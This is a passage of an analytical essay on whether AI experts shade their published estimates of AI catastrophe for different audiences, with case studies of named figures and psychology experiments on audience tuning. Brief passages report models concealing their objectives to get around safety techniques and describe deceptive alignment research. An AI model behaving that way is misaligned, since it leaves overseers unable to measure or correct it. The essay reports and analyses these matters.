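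The time between two statements can distort the comparison just as much. According to Globaia, the median AI researcher's estimate doubled between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, which is another 0.75 in log-odds if it started at 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, within about nine months, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040. Paired statements should therefore be no more than a few weeks apart, and closer together if a major AI model came out in between. Some speakers should also face the sceptical audience first and others second, so that a general rise in concern is not mistaken for an effect of the audience.

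### When a speaker gives no figure

An expert may tell a podcast host 30% and tell a legislature only that the risk is "serious". An analysis limited to speakers who gave both audiences a number would exclude her, even though her choice not to give the legislature a number may be the largest audience effect in the data. If enough speakers did this, the remaining pairs of numbers could show no effect.

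Researchers can test whether the audience affects people's decision to give a figure by counting those who gave one to only one of their two audiences. Suppose 15 people did so, 12 to colleagues and three to a committee. If the audience made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time.

A witness who answers a direct question about p(doom) with an adjective has avoided giving a number, but one who was never asked, and had five minutes to read a statement about chip exports, has not. Coders should record the adjective as it was said, because people mean different things by words such as "probably" and any conversion to a percentage would be the coder's opinion. Globaia handles this well by placing people who have never given a number in a separate band, with their own words.

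A refusal to give a number can also have nothing to do with the audience. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda declined to give one interviewer a number because he was not particularly confident in his answer and thought that asking for off-the-cuff numbers made them seem more important than they are. Those reasons apply to any audience. A refusal is evidence of tuning only if the same person gives numbers to other listeners.

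### An estimate written beforehand

If a speaker tells a committee 17% and her colleagues 34%, the two figures can show that her answer changed, but not which was closer to her credence. A dated estimate that she wrote before she knew whom she would be addressing gives a reference point. If she wrote 30%, the 17% needs explaining, but if she wrote 17%, the committee heard her usual view and the 34% needs explaining.

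A reference point also makes the shading formula testable. With her credence *c* known, one stated figure *r* to an audience at *a* is enough to calculate how much she shades:

λ = (c − r)/(r − a).

If her written estimate was 30% and λ is still 0.25, the formula predicts that she will tell her colleagues about 34%. If she tells them 20%, either the formula is wrong for her or something else changed.

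Some people have already written such documents. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, listed his estimates in *My AI Opinions* after someone misinterpreted his beliefs, so that he could refer people to them. Christiano wrote his post largely because people had misread numbers he gave on a podcast. The post and his Bankless interview appeared within days of each other, and their figures are close. The post gives 46% for the broad outcome and 11% for a takeover that kills most people, while in the interview he said "50-50" and 10–20%. This is the kind of pair the method calls for, and it shows no sign that he shaded his figures for either audience. But someone explaining an interview is unlikely to contradict it, and nobody measured what either audience believed.

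Published estimates also have an audience, and their authors may be reluctant to depart from them later. A better reference would be a private estimate that the speaker leaves with a third party before accepting invitations. It should give the usual range of her answers over several days, as one of Christiano's readers suggested to him, because a single written number is as noisy as a spoken one.

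### The nearest existing studies

No published study appears to have compared figures for AI risk that the same people gave to different audiences. The closest work, *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026), compares the wording of OpenAI's website articles, written for a general audience, with that of its research publications. "Ethics" or a related word appeared in 3.8% of 424 articles and 17.2% of 180 publications. Wilfley and colleagues attribute the difference partly to audience, since academic readers expect some mention of ethics. But research papers are usually longer, which gives any word more chances to appear, and many of the publications that used the term had outside co-authors.

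Other researchers have studied one kind of statement at a time. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examines what American companies tell investors about AI in their annual filings, but does not compare it with what they say elsewhere. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) analyses 14 texts by technology executives and investors. In 13 of them, the writer acknowledged a risk and then justified, managed or resolved it in technology's favour. A follow-up could check whether the same executives do this when they write for regulators.

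AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* compares public statements about when human-level AI will arrive with mostly anonymous survey answers. The public predictions were earlier, by less than a decade on a very rough estimate. Shading could produce that gap, but so could selection, because people with startling predictions are more likely to volunteer them. The two sets of predictions came from different people, so the comparison cannot distinguish the two explanations.

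## What named AI experts have told legislators, investors, podcast audiences and peers

Six well-known people have spoken about AI catastrophe often enough that we can try a within-speaker comparison by hand.

### Sam Altman

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has mostly described the danger in words rather than numbers.

| Date | Venue | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Personal blog | Superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" |
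| June 2015 | Public remark while co-founding OpenAI | AI will "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", but there will be great companies first |
| January 2023 | StrictlyVC, an event for start-up investors | The bad case is "lights out for all of us" |
| May 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | If the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong" |
| November 2023 | Interview | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" |
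| September 2024 | Blog post, *The Intelligence Age* | The only specific downside he names is upheaval in the labour market |

Four of these statements appear in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a 2024 article in the newsletter Obsolete. The article argues that Altman began to play down the risk of extinction as OpenAI neared profitability and he came closer to power.

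Most of the statements are compatible, however. AI could be the greatest threat to humanity with a 5% chance of causing extinction if every other threat is smaller, and someone who puts that chance at 40% can truthfully say he doesn't think we will all go extinct. Only the June 2015 remark, which was at least partly a joke, clearly conflicts with the later ones, because "probably, most likely" means more than 50%.

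At the May 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was in the chair, quoted Altman's 2015 line about the continued existence of humanity and suggested that Altman might have had the effect on jobs in mind. Blumenthal called that effect his own biggest nightmare, then asked Altman what his was and whether he shared the concern. Altman talked about jobs and did not correct Blumenthal, although his 2015 blog post had been about machines that might kill everyone. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, then told the senators that Altman's worst fear was not employment and that Altman had never told them what it was. Only then did Altman say that his worst fear was of the industry causing "significant harm to the world".

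Altman's answer looks like audience tuning, since he discussed the worry Blumenthal had just announced. But Blumenthal had asked two questions at once, and Altman may have answered the easier one. Two weeks later Altman signed the public statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, which he would hardly have done if he had wanted to hide his worry about extinction from legislators.

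Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 for a Commerce Committee hearing about winning the AI race. The chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be to copy the European Union and make companies get government approval in advance. Altman said it would be "disastrous". At his 2023 hearing, he had proposed an agency to license the most powerful models. He could have made both statements without changing his estimate of the danger, because they concern policy, and the policies differed. The 2023 licence was for models above some threshold of capability, while Cruz asked about a "heavy-handed" process.

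Altman may have adjusted his words for investors and governments, but the main alternative explanation is that he became less worried. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative* accepts this as possible, but its author would bet that what the founders said a decade ago was close to what they believed then, before they had investors and regulators to think about. That bet puts too much trust in what Altman said in 2015. He was then setting up a laboratory whose stated purpose was safe AI, and he needed the support of donors and researchers who worried about the subject, so he had reason to adjust his words for them too.

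### Dario Amodei

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given fairly steady numbers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports his p(doom) as 10–25% and explains the term as the probability that AI destroys humanity. When Amodei gave that range in 2023 on *The Logan Bartlett Show*, a technology podcast, he was estimating something broader, the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. He included misuse by people or nations, conflict that AI might provoke, and societies failing to cope. Someone could give a catastrophe of that kind a 25% chance while putting the chance of extinction at 3%.

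In 2025 he told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That figure was at the top of his earlier range, so it isn't evidence that he had grown more worried. The phrase is also too vague to tell whether he was answering the same question.

*Machines of Loving Grace*, a 14,000-word essay about how good the world could be if AI goes well, came out between the two, in October 2024. According to Obsolete, Amodei wrote it partly in response to his reputation as a "doomer". He therefore changed his emphasis because of how people saw him, which is a kind of audience effect. But the figure he gave the following year was no lower than before.

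Amodei gave no such percentage when he testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in July 2023, the same year he gave one to a podcast audience. He told the senators about risks on three time scales, and placed the danger that a sufficiently powerful AI could threaten humanity as a whole at the extreme end of the long-term risks. He focused mostly on biological weapons, which he thought AI might help many more people make within two or three years.

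Amodei may have avoided giving a number because he thought it would make him sound like a crank. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quotes the senior Democrat on one congressional committee as saying that when people bring "extreme predictions", it "usually undermines their credibility". A witness who expects that reaction has good reason not to state his p(doom). Amodei may also have chosen the risk that legislators could do something about. They can require companies to test whether models give help with pathogens, but it's less obvious how they should act on a p(doom) of "10–25%".

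### Anthropic's share prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering. American rules require companies going public to tell investors what could go wrong. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, gives their length as 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public. Length is a poor measure of alarm, though, since Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words.

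ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's main sentence on existential risk. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", regulators and others that sufficiently advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Neither this sentence nor the other passages journalists quoted contain a probability. An investor who read only this sentence would not learn that the chief executive was among those within the organisation who had raised the concern, or that he had given a probability for it.

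Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks Anthropic wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and that it is "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

Anthropic's wording partly supports him. The company used "we" when it described the benefits, writing "We believe this abundance of AI will rapidly transform every sector" of the economy. It also used "we" for its commercial worries about computing power, writing that "we may be unable to train models that remain competitive". When it mentioned the end of humanity, it did not use "we" and reported only that concerns existed.

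Other passages are more direct. Anthropic stated in its own voice that its most capable models had shown abilities that could help people develop chemical or biological weapons, and that there was a risk of AI systems taking harmful actions "independently and at scale without human intervention". It also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure how well they were aligned. These passages suggest that Anthropic wasn't trying to hide the subject. The pattern may have more to do with proof, since securities lawyers dislike assertions that a client can't back up, and nobody can document extinction the way Anthropic can document what its models did in a test.

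The filing is weak evidence of how high Anthropic's leaders think the existential risk is. Investors can sue a company for omitting a material risk, so Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted existential risk in the document whether its leaders put the probability at 1% or 25%. The lack of a percentage also shows little, because risk factors seldom include one. Mowshowitz's complaint still holds, because legal pressure to disclose the risk doesn't explain why the company described it so distantly.

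A writer for The State of AI, an industry website, had predicted in September that Anthropic's prospectus would describe catastrophe as regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability. The prediction was about half right. Anthropic did mention risks to humanity, but it also warned that a serious incident involving anyone's AI could bring "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business". According to Nolan, it added that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

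The prospectus can't be treated as a second statement by Amodei and compared with his 25%, because lawyers, bankers and executives all contribute to a prospectus. He might have chosen other words if he had written it alone.

### Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, usually puts the existential risk from AI at 10–20%. In December 2024, he gave BBC radio that range for human extinction within 30 years. Six months earlier, in a Q&A at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, he had said that he actually thought the existential risk was "more than 50 percent", as quoted in If Anyone Builds It.

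He explained at METR that he usually avoided giving the higher figure because other people thought the risk was lower, and that 10–20% seemed plausible to him once he took account of the opinions of everyone he knew. He may have been treating their disagreement as evidence, though his explanation sounds like an admission that he shaded his answer. A forecaster who learns that well-informed colleagues disagree with her should usually move toward their view, even if none of them will ever hear her answer.

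Deferring to peers and pleasing an audience can produce the same number, so one figure given to one audience can't show which the speaker was doing. Suppose Hinton's own view is 50% and his peers' is 5%, the median in the survey of AI researchers. If he says 15% out of deference, he is giving their view about 59% of the weight in log-odds. A speaker who privately still believes 50% after hearing all the arguments, but wants to please an audience that believes 5%, would also say 15% if λ, which measures her dislike of disagreement, were about 1.4.

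A speaker who defers to her peers will give 15% to any audience, because her peers stay the same, while a speaker who wants to please will say something close to 50% to an audience that believes 50%. Hinton gave the lower figure to the general public and both figures to a technical audience that was probably more worried than most. This fits the deference account a little less well, because he volunteered his more alarming view to people likely to share it. But he also told them which figure he normally gives and why, which people who adjust their answers to please an audience don't usually do.

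When Hinton says "Other people think it's less," he may be expressing respect for their evidence, reluctance to stand out, or both, and he might not know in what proportion. His wording also differed between the two occasions, since the BBC figure was for extinction within 30 years and the METR remark was about an existential threat with no date. Still, he is the only person considered here who told listeners in one sitting both what he thinks by himself and what he thinks after hearing from everyone else, and more experts should do the same.

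### Elon Musk

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, has warned about AI for more than a decade. At the Abundance Summit, a gathering of entrepreneurs, in March 2024, he said there was some chance that AI would end humanity, and that he probably agreed with Hinton that it was about 10 or 20%. In October 2024 he told an investment conference in Riyadh that AI would most likely be great, with perhaps a 10–20% chance that it "goes bad". In February 2025 he told the podcast host Joe Rogan that the chance of annihilation was 20%.

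Musk's figures hardly change from one audience to another. If he were reassuring investors, he would probably have given a lower figure in Riyadh, and if he were using alarm to sell AI, he would probably have given a higher one there. But he gave nearly the same range for outcomes of different severity, first the end of humanity, then AI going bad, then annihilation, so he is not reporting a very precise belief and may just be repeating a favourite number.

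Musk's reliance on Hinton is a problem for anyone counting how many experts agree. Hinton's 10–20% is a compromise between his own view and other people's. If Musk adopts it, and a third person then moves toward 10–20% because both men say so, that person is counting the same evidence twice. A list of p(doom) figures can therefore show a lot of agreement that comes from a few people listening to each other.

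Musk's company filings offer little to compare with his answer to Rogan. xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose share prospectus, by Ortutay's count, had 38 pages of risk factors out of more than 250, covering rockets and satellites as well as AI. In one disclosure, SpaceX warns that features of the chatbot Grok, such as its "Unhinged" voice mode, could lead to misinformation, harassment and enforcement action. These harms fall far short of annihilation, but SpaceX had no reason to address Rogan's question in a warning about a product. A fair comparison would need a SpaceX statement on extinction risk, and even that would be in the company's words, not necessarily Musk's.

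### Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He had spent three years training AI models at the two companies. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces the posts. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people express fear privately.

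If that is accurate, it is direct testimony that AI insiders tone down their public statements about risk. A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* similarly complained of a habit of "low-balling" AI risk in public writing. Coxon was better placed to know, but he named nobody and gave no figures, so outsiders can't compare anyone's private statement with a public one. Solender reports that he had also been at Anthropic for only four months. Private conversation has an audience too, and a researcher who tells worried colleagues that she is frightened may be fitting in just as much as an executive who sounds calm on television.

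In a reply supporting Coxon, Evan Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. His post gave no condition, but Maxwell's account adds "without proper safeguards", and its headline changes "more than 10%" to "10%". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) keeps the inequality. "More than 10%" is only a lower bound, so someone who believed the chance was 60% could honestly say it.

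Hubinger had given figures before. In 2022 he published a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, about the possibility that an AI system would behave well in training to hide other goals. He had given versions of it at Anthropic, at the research group Redwood Research and to research fellows. When a reader asked for numbers in the discussion below the transcript, he gave several "off the top of my head", including about a 60% chance of an existential catastrophe from this cause alone and about 80% from AI in general.

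The gap between the 80% Hubinger gave alignment researchers and the 10% he gave the public, 3.6 in log-odds, overstates how much he adjusted his estimate for his audience. He had written in 2022 that about 80% of the existential risk did not involve extinction. That leaves a fifth of 80%, or 16%, for extinction, which he rounded to about 20%.

| | 2022 discussion | 2026 post |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Alignment researchers and enthusiasts | Anyone on X |
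| Any existential catastrophe | About 80% | Not given |
| Extinction | About 16–20% | More than 10% |
| Time limit | None stated | Next decade |

For the same outcome, the estimates of 16% and 10% differ by only 0.54 in log-odds. The 2026 figure covers a shorter period and is a minimum, so even that small difference may not exist. Hubinger's record is the best example here of an apparent audience effect that disappears once the definitions are matched.

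Hubinger may still have chosen which outcome to discuss based on his audience. In 2022 most of his worry concerned futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. If that was still true in 2026, he left out most of what worried him when he told the public only about extinction. But he may have mentioned only extinction because he was answering Coxon, who had written "kill us all".

Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, many more than earlier resignations by safety researchers had. Fortune (2026) attributes this partly to the public's mood. When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, organised opposition to data centres barely existed. Polls showed opinion turning sharply against them in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of Americans in one survey opposed building them rapidly. The public's mood had changed more than the researchers' message. Because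 the public remembers statements that suited its mood, a researcher who collects only famous ones will find experts who seem to agree with their listeners.

### Paul Christiano

When Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that he expected humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if anyone built it without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die" in that case. According to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

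In November Christiano gave probability estimates at the Hinton Lectures, a public event hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes two of them. Christiano said that if people built AI as quickly as they could and in the easiest way, they would face "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". He put the overall chance at "maybe 20 percent" that within a year AI misalignment would prevent his listeners from going about life normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage.

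The coin-flip estimate is conditional and has no deadline, while the 20% estimate is unconditional, has a deadline, and also covers harm to people from something short of a takeover. Wilkins conflates the two, opening with the suggestion that a coin toss may be the best odds of avoiding a takeover "over the next year or so". A reader who remembered only that sentence would think Christiano's figure for the coming year was 50%.

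Christiano also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason that most of them would die. This doesn't necessarily imply a third, higher figure, because the most likely cause only has to be more likely than each of the others. In rich countries the leading cause of death accounts for roughly a quarter of deaths, so the remark could be true if the chance of dying in an AI accident were not much more than 25%.

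The coin flip is close to Christiano's 2023 estimate of about 50% for a takeover if nobody tried to prevent one. His 2026 estimate of a 20% risk within one year is new. In the 2022 discussion of Hubinger's talk, he had put the total risk from misaligned AI at about 20% for the whole century. Spread evenly over the remaining 78 years, that is less than 0.3% a year, so the 2026 estimate is around 70 times as high. He would not have spread the risk evenly, and the 2026 estimate covers some lesser harms, but no reasonable adjustment removes a gap that size, so his concern has grown greatly.

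The audience probably doesn't explain such an increase. AI changed a great deal between 2022 and 2026, and Christiano had described the danger as near-term in September, before he faced that audience. People who attend a lecture series named after Hinton probably worry about AI, and a speaker might want to match their concern or push them to act, but it's hard to see how the figure would have helped Christiano with his new colleagues on the board. Wilkins thought Christiano's position so strange that he compared him to a *Terminator 2* character who learns that his work will destroy the world and keeps going to the office.

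### Marketing, reassurance and sincere belief

Axios reports that many people who read Hubinger's post saw it as either a communications disaster or "fear marketing", weeks before a share sale that might value Anthropic at $2 trillion. In the marketing view, a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. Some critics add that talk of a distant apocalypse distracts governments from regulating present harms.

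*Is the AI Doomsday Narrative* replies that if predicting doom were good for business, the biggest technology companies would be doing it. In late 2024, nine of the ten most valuable companies in the world were technology firms, and their leaders mostly dismissed such predictions. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the danger overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, compared AI to a microwave oven. Musk was the only current head of one of these companies to call AI an existential risk outright.

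This refutes the idea of an industry-wide conspiracy, but it doesn't clear Anthropic, because an alarming message could easily help one firm's business and hurt another's. Amazon sells groceries and cloud storage, and has nothing to gain from frightening people, whereas Anthropic markets itself as careful with a dangerous technology. Ortutay writes that AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, is in some ways the company's "main selling point".

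Better evidence against the marketing account comes from people who had nothing to sell. Hinton had left Google before he gave any of the figures above. Hubinger estimated a 16–20% chance of extinction before he worked at Anthropic. Before OpenAI was founded, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Coxon gave up his equity when he resigned. The prospectus is also evidence against the marketing account. If Anthropic used extinction to attract investors, the prospectus should have been its most alarming document, but the company expressed confidence about the benefits instead. Still, sincere beliefs can be profitable, and a company may be happy to let its employees voice those that help the brand.

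The opposite account is that executives play down the risk for investors and governments. Altman's record fits this fairly well, as does a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, retold by Obsolete. In 2014, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. The incident shows that at least one executive cared how a warning would sound to legislators, but not that he believed the warning.

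Other apparent cases are weaker. In February 2023 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, agreed that runaway AI would be a real problem if it happened. In June he told *WIRED* magazine that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up", meaning AI with general human abilities. He may have believed both all along, since the first answer is about how bad runaway AI would be and the second is about whether AGI is coming.

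Several records contradict the reassurance account. Christiano became more alarming in public after he joined OpenAI's board. Amodei gave the top of his range in 2025, when Anthropic was far larger than in 2023. Musk told investors in Riyadh what he told everyone else. Hubinger's post was far from reassuring, even though he wrote it as an employee.

Together, the two accounts can explain any figure an executive gives, treating a high one as marketing and a low one as an attempt to soothe investors. A critic who holds both should say in advance which audiences will hear which figure. Nobody seems to have done this, and the records don't suggest an obvious rule.

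The remaining explanation is sincere reporting. It predicts that a person's figures will agree once we match the outcome, period and conditions, unless the evidence has changed. Hubinger's figures agree, and Musk's roughly agree. Christiano's don't, but he had four years of very rapid progress in AI to react to. An employee at one of the leading companies told Obsolete's author that they had discussed the matter with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings" and usually found the concern genuine. This anonymous testimony is weak evidence on its own, but it also supports sincere reporting.

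Altman's statements are the hardest to accept as sincere. In 2015 he said AI would "most likely" end the world, but in 2023 he said he didn't think we would go extinct. Between those years, AI grew far more capable and many of his peers became more worried. He may have had reasons to change his mind, such as finding that language models were easier to steer than he had expected. He may also have been joking in 2015 or trying to reassure people in 2023. We have no number from either year, so we can't tell how far his view moved.

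Sincerity would not make the figures right. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, the computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves. He thinks the laboratories' leaders are strongly influenced by a Silicon Valley ideology of technological salvation, and suspects that they see themselves as prophets. Although Newport is among their most hostile critics, his explanation depends on their believing what they say.

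### The closest pairs

No pair of statements in these records meets the standard for a fair comparison, but some come nearer than others.

| Speaker | Statements | What spoils the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Investors' event in January 2023, Senate in May 2023 | No probability in either, and the senator steered him toward jobs |
| Amodei | Podcast and Senate testimony, both 2023 | A number in only one of them |
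| Hinton | More than 50% and 10–20%, both explained at METR in 2024 | One audience, and two kinds of estimate |
| Musk | Entrepreneurs in March 2024, investors in October 2024 | "End humanity" became "goes bad", and nobody measured either audience |
| Hubinger | Specialist discussion in 2022, X in 2026 | Four years apart, with different time limits |
| Christiano | Written statements in September 2026, lecture in November 2026 | No probability in the first |

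Musk's pair of statements comes closest to a test of audience tuning. It shows no shift between audiences, but a single pair from someone who tends to repeat the same number is very weak evidence. Amodei gave the podcast audience 10–25% and the senators no number. As far as the record shows, no senator asked him for one, so the difference may not reflect audience tuning, though it is also what we would expect from someone who thought a percentage would make the senators respect him less.

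## How a message fitted to its audience changes the speaker's memory and judgment

If a researcher who puts a probability at 30% tells a committee 17% and then gives her colleagues the same figure, she may have changed her mind while preparing for the hearing. Or she may have lowered the figure to suit the committee and then come to believe it because she had said it. In that case she is sincere with her colleagues, but the committee still influenced what she told them.

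Psychologists have studied this second possibility in the laboratory since 1978, mostly with descriptions of people instead of probabilities.

### Persistent or stubborn

In a typical saying-is-believing experiment, a student goes through the following steps:

1. The experimenter asks her to describe a man called Michael, without naming him, to another volunteer. This volunteer knows Michael and will try to pick him out of a group from her description.
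2. The experimenter mentions in passing that the other volunteer likes Michael, or that he dislikes him. Chance decides which she hears.
3. She reads a short essay about Michael's behaviour.
4. She writes her description and sends it.
5. After a delay, she writes down the original essay as accurately as she can.

Students read an essay about Michael and describe him to a listener, supposedly another volunteer, who does not exist. The essay consists of passages that a reader could take as praise or criticism. *Shared Reality* (Higgins et al., 2021) gives an example in which Michael finishes whatever he has decided to do, however long or difficult it is, and seldom changes his mind even when he probably should. Students who think their listener likes Michael tend to call him persistent, and those who think their listener dislikes him tend to call him stubborn. When they later try to reproduce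 the essay, their version is slanted the same way as their message.

Higgins and Rholes found this bias in their 1978 experiments, even among participants who first had to recall the essay two weeks later. Recall was not biased among participants who learned the listener's attitude, read the essay and expected to write a message but never wrote one. Knowing the listener's attitude was therefore not enough to change what people remembered.

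An older experiment suggests otherwise. As Manis, Cornell and Moore (1974) describe it, in 1958 Schramm and Danielson gave people arguments for and against lowering the voting age. The participants expected to use them in a speech for a contest whose sponsor either favoured or opposed the change. A week later, they remembered more of the arguments that supported the sponsor's position. This suggests that preparing for an audience may be enough to make memory one-sided, and the task is closer to a debate about AI than describing Michael is. But the finding is that participants recalled the arguments selectively, which is different from misremembering what the arguments said.

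### A view that two people share

Higgins and Rholes first attributed their result to the words people chose. Someone who has labelled Michael "stubborn" will use that label when she tries to reconstruct the essay. If this were the whole explanation, it would not matter who the listener was or how he responded.

Higgins later proposed that the listener matters because people want to understand the world and feel connected to others, and they can do both by creating a *shared reality*, the experience of holding the same view of something as another person. Once the speaker feels that the listener shares her view of Michael, it feels like a fact about him rather than one person's opinion. She then relies on her message to remember him. If she doesn't feel that they share a view, Higgins's theory predicts that she won't rely on the message, even though she wrote it.

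Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, tested this in three experiments with students at the University of Cologne. In the first, ten minutes after the students had written their messages, the researchers told half of them that the listener had correctly identified Michael and the other half that the listener had failed to. In the second, the listener was either a fellow student or a trainee at a nearby hairdressing school, and no one received feedback. The third combined the two comparisons. Coders who did not know which group a student was in rated the tone of her recall from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive).

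| Experiment | Listener | Recall if he liked Michael | Recall if he disliked Michael | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (65 students) | Identified Michael | 0.84 | −0.63 | 1.47 |
| | Failed to identify him | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 2 (66 students) | Fellow student | 0.91 | −0.82 | 1.73 |
| | Trainee hairdresser | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| 3 (127 students) | Fellow student, identified Michael | 1.22 | −0.72 | 1.94 |
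| | Fellow student, failed | −0.13 | −0.24 | 0.11 |
| | Trainee hairdresser, identified Michael | 0.28 | −0.57 | 0.85 |
| | Trainee hairdresser, failed | −0.13 | −0.16 | 0.03 |

Students told that their listener had failed showed almost no bias, far less than the others, although they had fitted their messages to him about as much. They heard about the failure only after writing, so how they wrote the message cannot explain the difference.

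The evidence that the bias requires speaker and listener to belong to the same group is weaker. In the second experiment, the bias was significantly larger with a fellow student than with a trainee hairdresser. In the third, it was again larger with a fellow student, but the difference was not significant. Echterhoff and his co-authors count this as a replication because the bias was significant for fellow students and not for hairdressers. But one result can be significant and another not, even when the two don't differ reliably from each other. They suggest that clear success made up for the students' initial doubts about a hairdresser's judgment.

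In the last two experiments, the researchers also asked students how much they would trust the listener's judgment of other people. Students who trusted him more showed more bias. In the third experiment, the tone of the message predicted the tone of recall among students with high trust (a correlation of 0.44) but not among those with low trust (0.01). Trust is therefore a plausible explanation for why a message changes the speaker's memory, but the researchers could not assign it at random, and people who trust strangers may differ in other ways.

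### Could the students have been reasoning well?

Some of what looks like bias may be sensible learning. The listener supposedly knew Michael personally, so his opinion was evidence about Michael. If he recognised Michael from a description that called him stubborn, that was further evidence that the description fitted. If he didn't recognise Michael, the writer had good reason to doubt the description.

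This explanation accounts fairly well for what students believed about Michael. It doesn't justify their errors in recall, because the experimenter had asked for the exact words of the essay, which the listener's opinion could not change. It also doesn't easily explain why participants in the 1978 study who knew the listener's attitude but wrote no message showed no bias, since they had the same evidence about Michael.

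An expert whose view moves toward her colleagues' may have learned something from them, as Geoffrey Hinton may have done. The change is more worrying when it comes from what she said to them, which is the saying-is-believing effect, than when it comes from what they know.

### Paid and playful messages

If people believe their message because they want to share a view with the listener, they shouldn't believe one that they fitted to the listener for some other reason. Echterhoff and others tested this in 2008 by offering some participants money to write a message that suited the listener and telling others to exaggerate for fun. Higgins et al. give the average tone of the messages and of the later recall on the same scale as before. In each pair below, the first number is for a listener who liked Michael and the second is for one who disliked him.

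| Reason for fitting the message | Tone of message | Tone of recall |
|---|---|---|
| None given (the usual procedure) | 1.60 and −0.50 | 1.06 and 0.13 |
| Money | 2.60 and −1.60 | 0.29 and 0.30 |
| Entertainment | 3.80 and −4.60 | 0.68 and 0.66 |

People who wrote for money or fun distorted their messages far more than the others, but the listener's attitude did not affect what they later recalled. So the size of a distortion is a poor guide to how much the speaker's own view will change. If the same holds for probabilities, a researcher who knowingly cuts her figure from 30% to 5% to please a funder could keep believing 30%, while one who tells a friend 25% without quite noticing the change might end up believing 25%.

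In *Shared-Reality Effects on Memory* (2010), Kopietz, Hellmann and colleagues found a similar result among 156 students, some of whom they openly instructed to write positively or negatively. Students who followed the instruction fitted their messages closely to the listener but showed no significant bias in recall. Among students who received no such instruction, recall differed by 0.95 standard deviations depending on whether the listener liked Michael.

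In the earlier experiments, participants always knew the listener's attitude before they read the essay, so it could have influenced how they understood the text. Kopietz and colleagues told half of their students the listener's attitude only after they had read the essay, and the bias was about as strong. This version is closer to an expert's situation, because experts usually study the evidence long before they know whom they will be talking to.

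However, knowing that they are slanting a message doesn't always protect speakers' memory. In a 2002 experiment by Alexander Todorov, explicitly telling people to suit their message to the listener removed the bias in their impressions of the man they had described, but not in their memory of the essay. The students in the 2010 experiment didn't show this memory bias, and it isn't clear why the results differ.

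### Experts, superiors and people one likes

Listeners from another group can influence a speaker's memory more if they seem to know the subject. German students who described someone to a Turkish listener usually fitted their message to him but did not remember the person differently afterwards. In four experiments published in 2017, Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins found that the message biased memory more when the person described was also Turkish, presumably because the listener would understand him better. The bias was also stronger when three Turkish listeners agreed with one another, and when participants actually produced a message. When all these conditions were met, it was as large as with a German listener.

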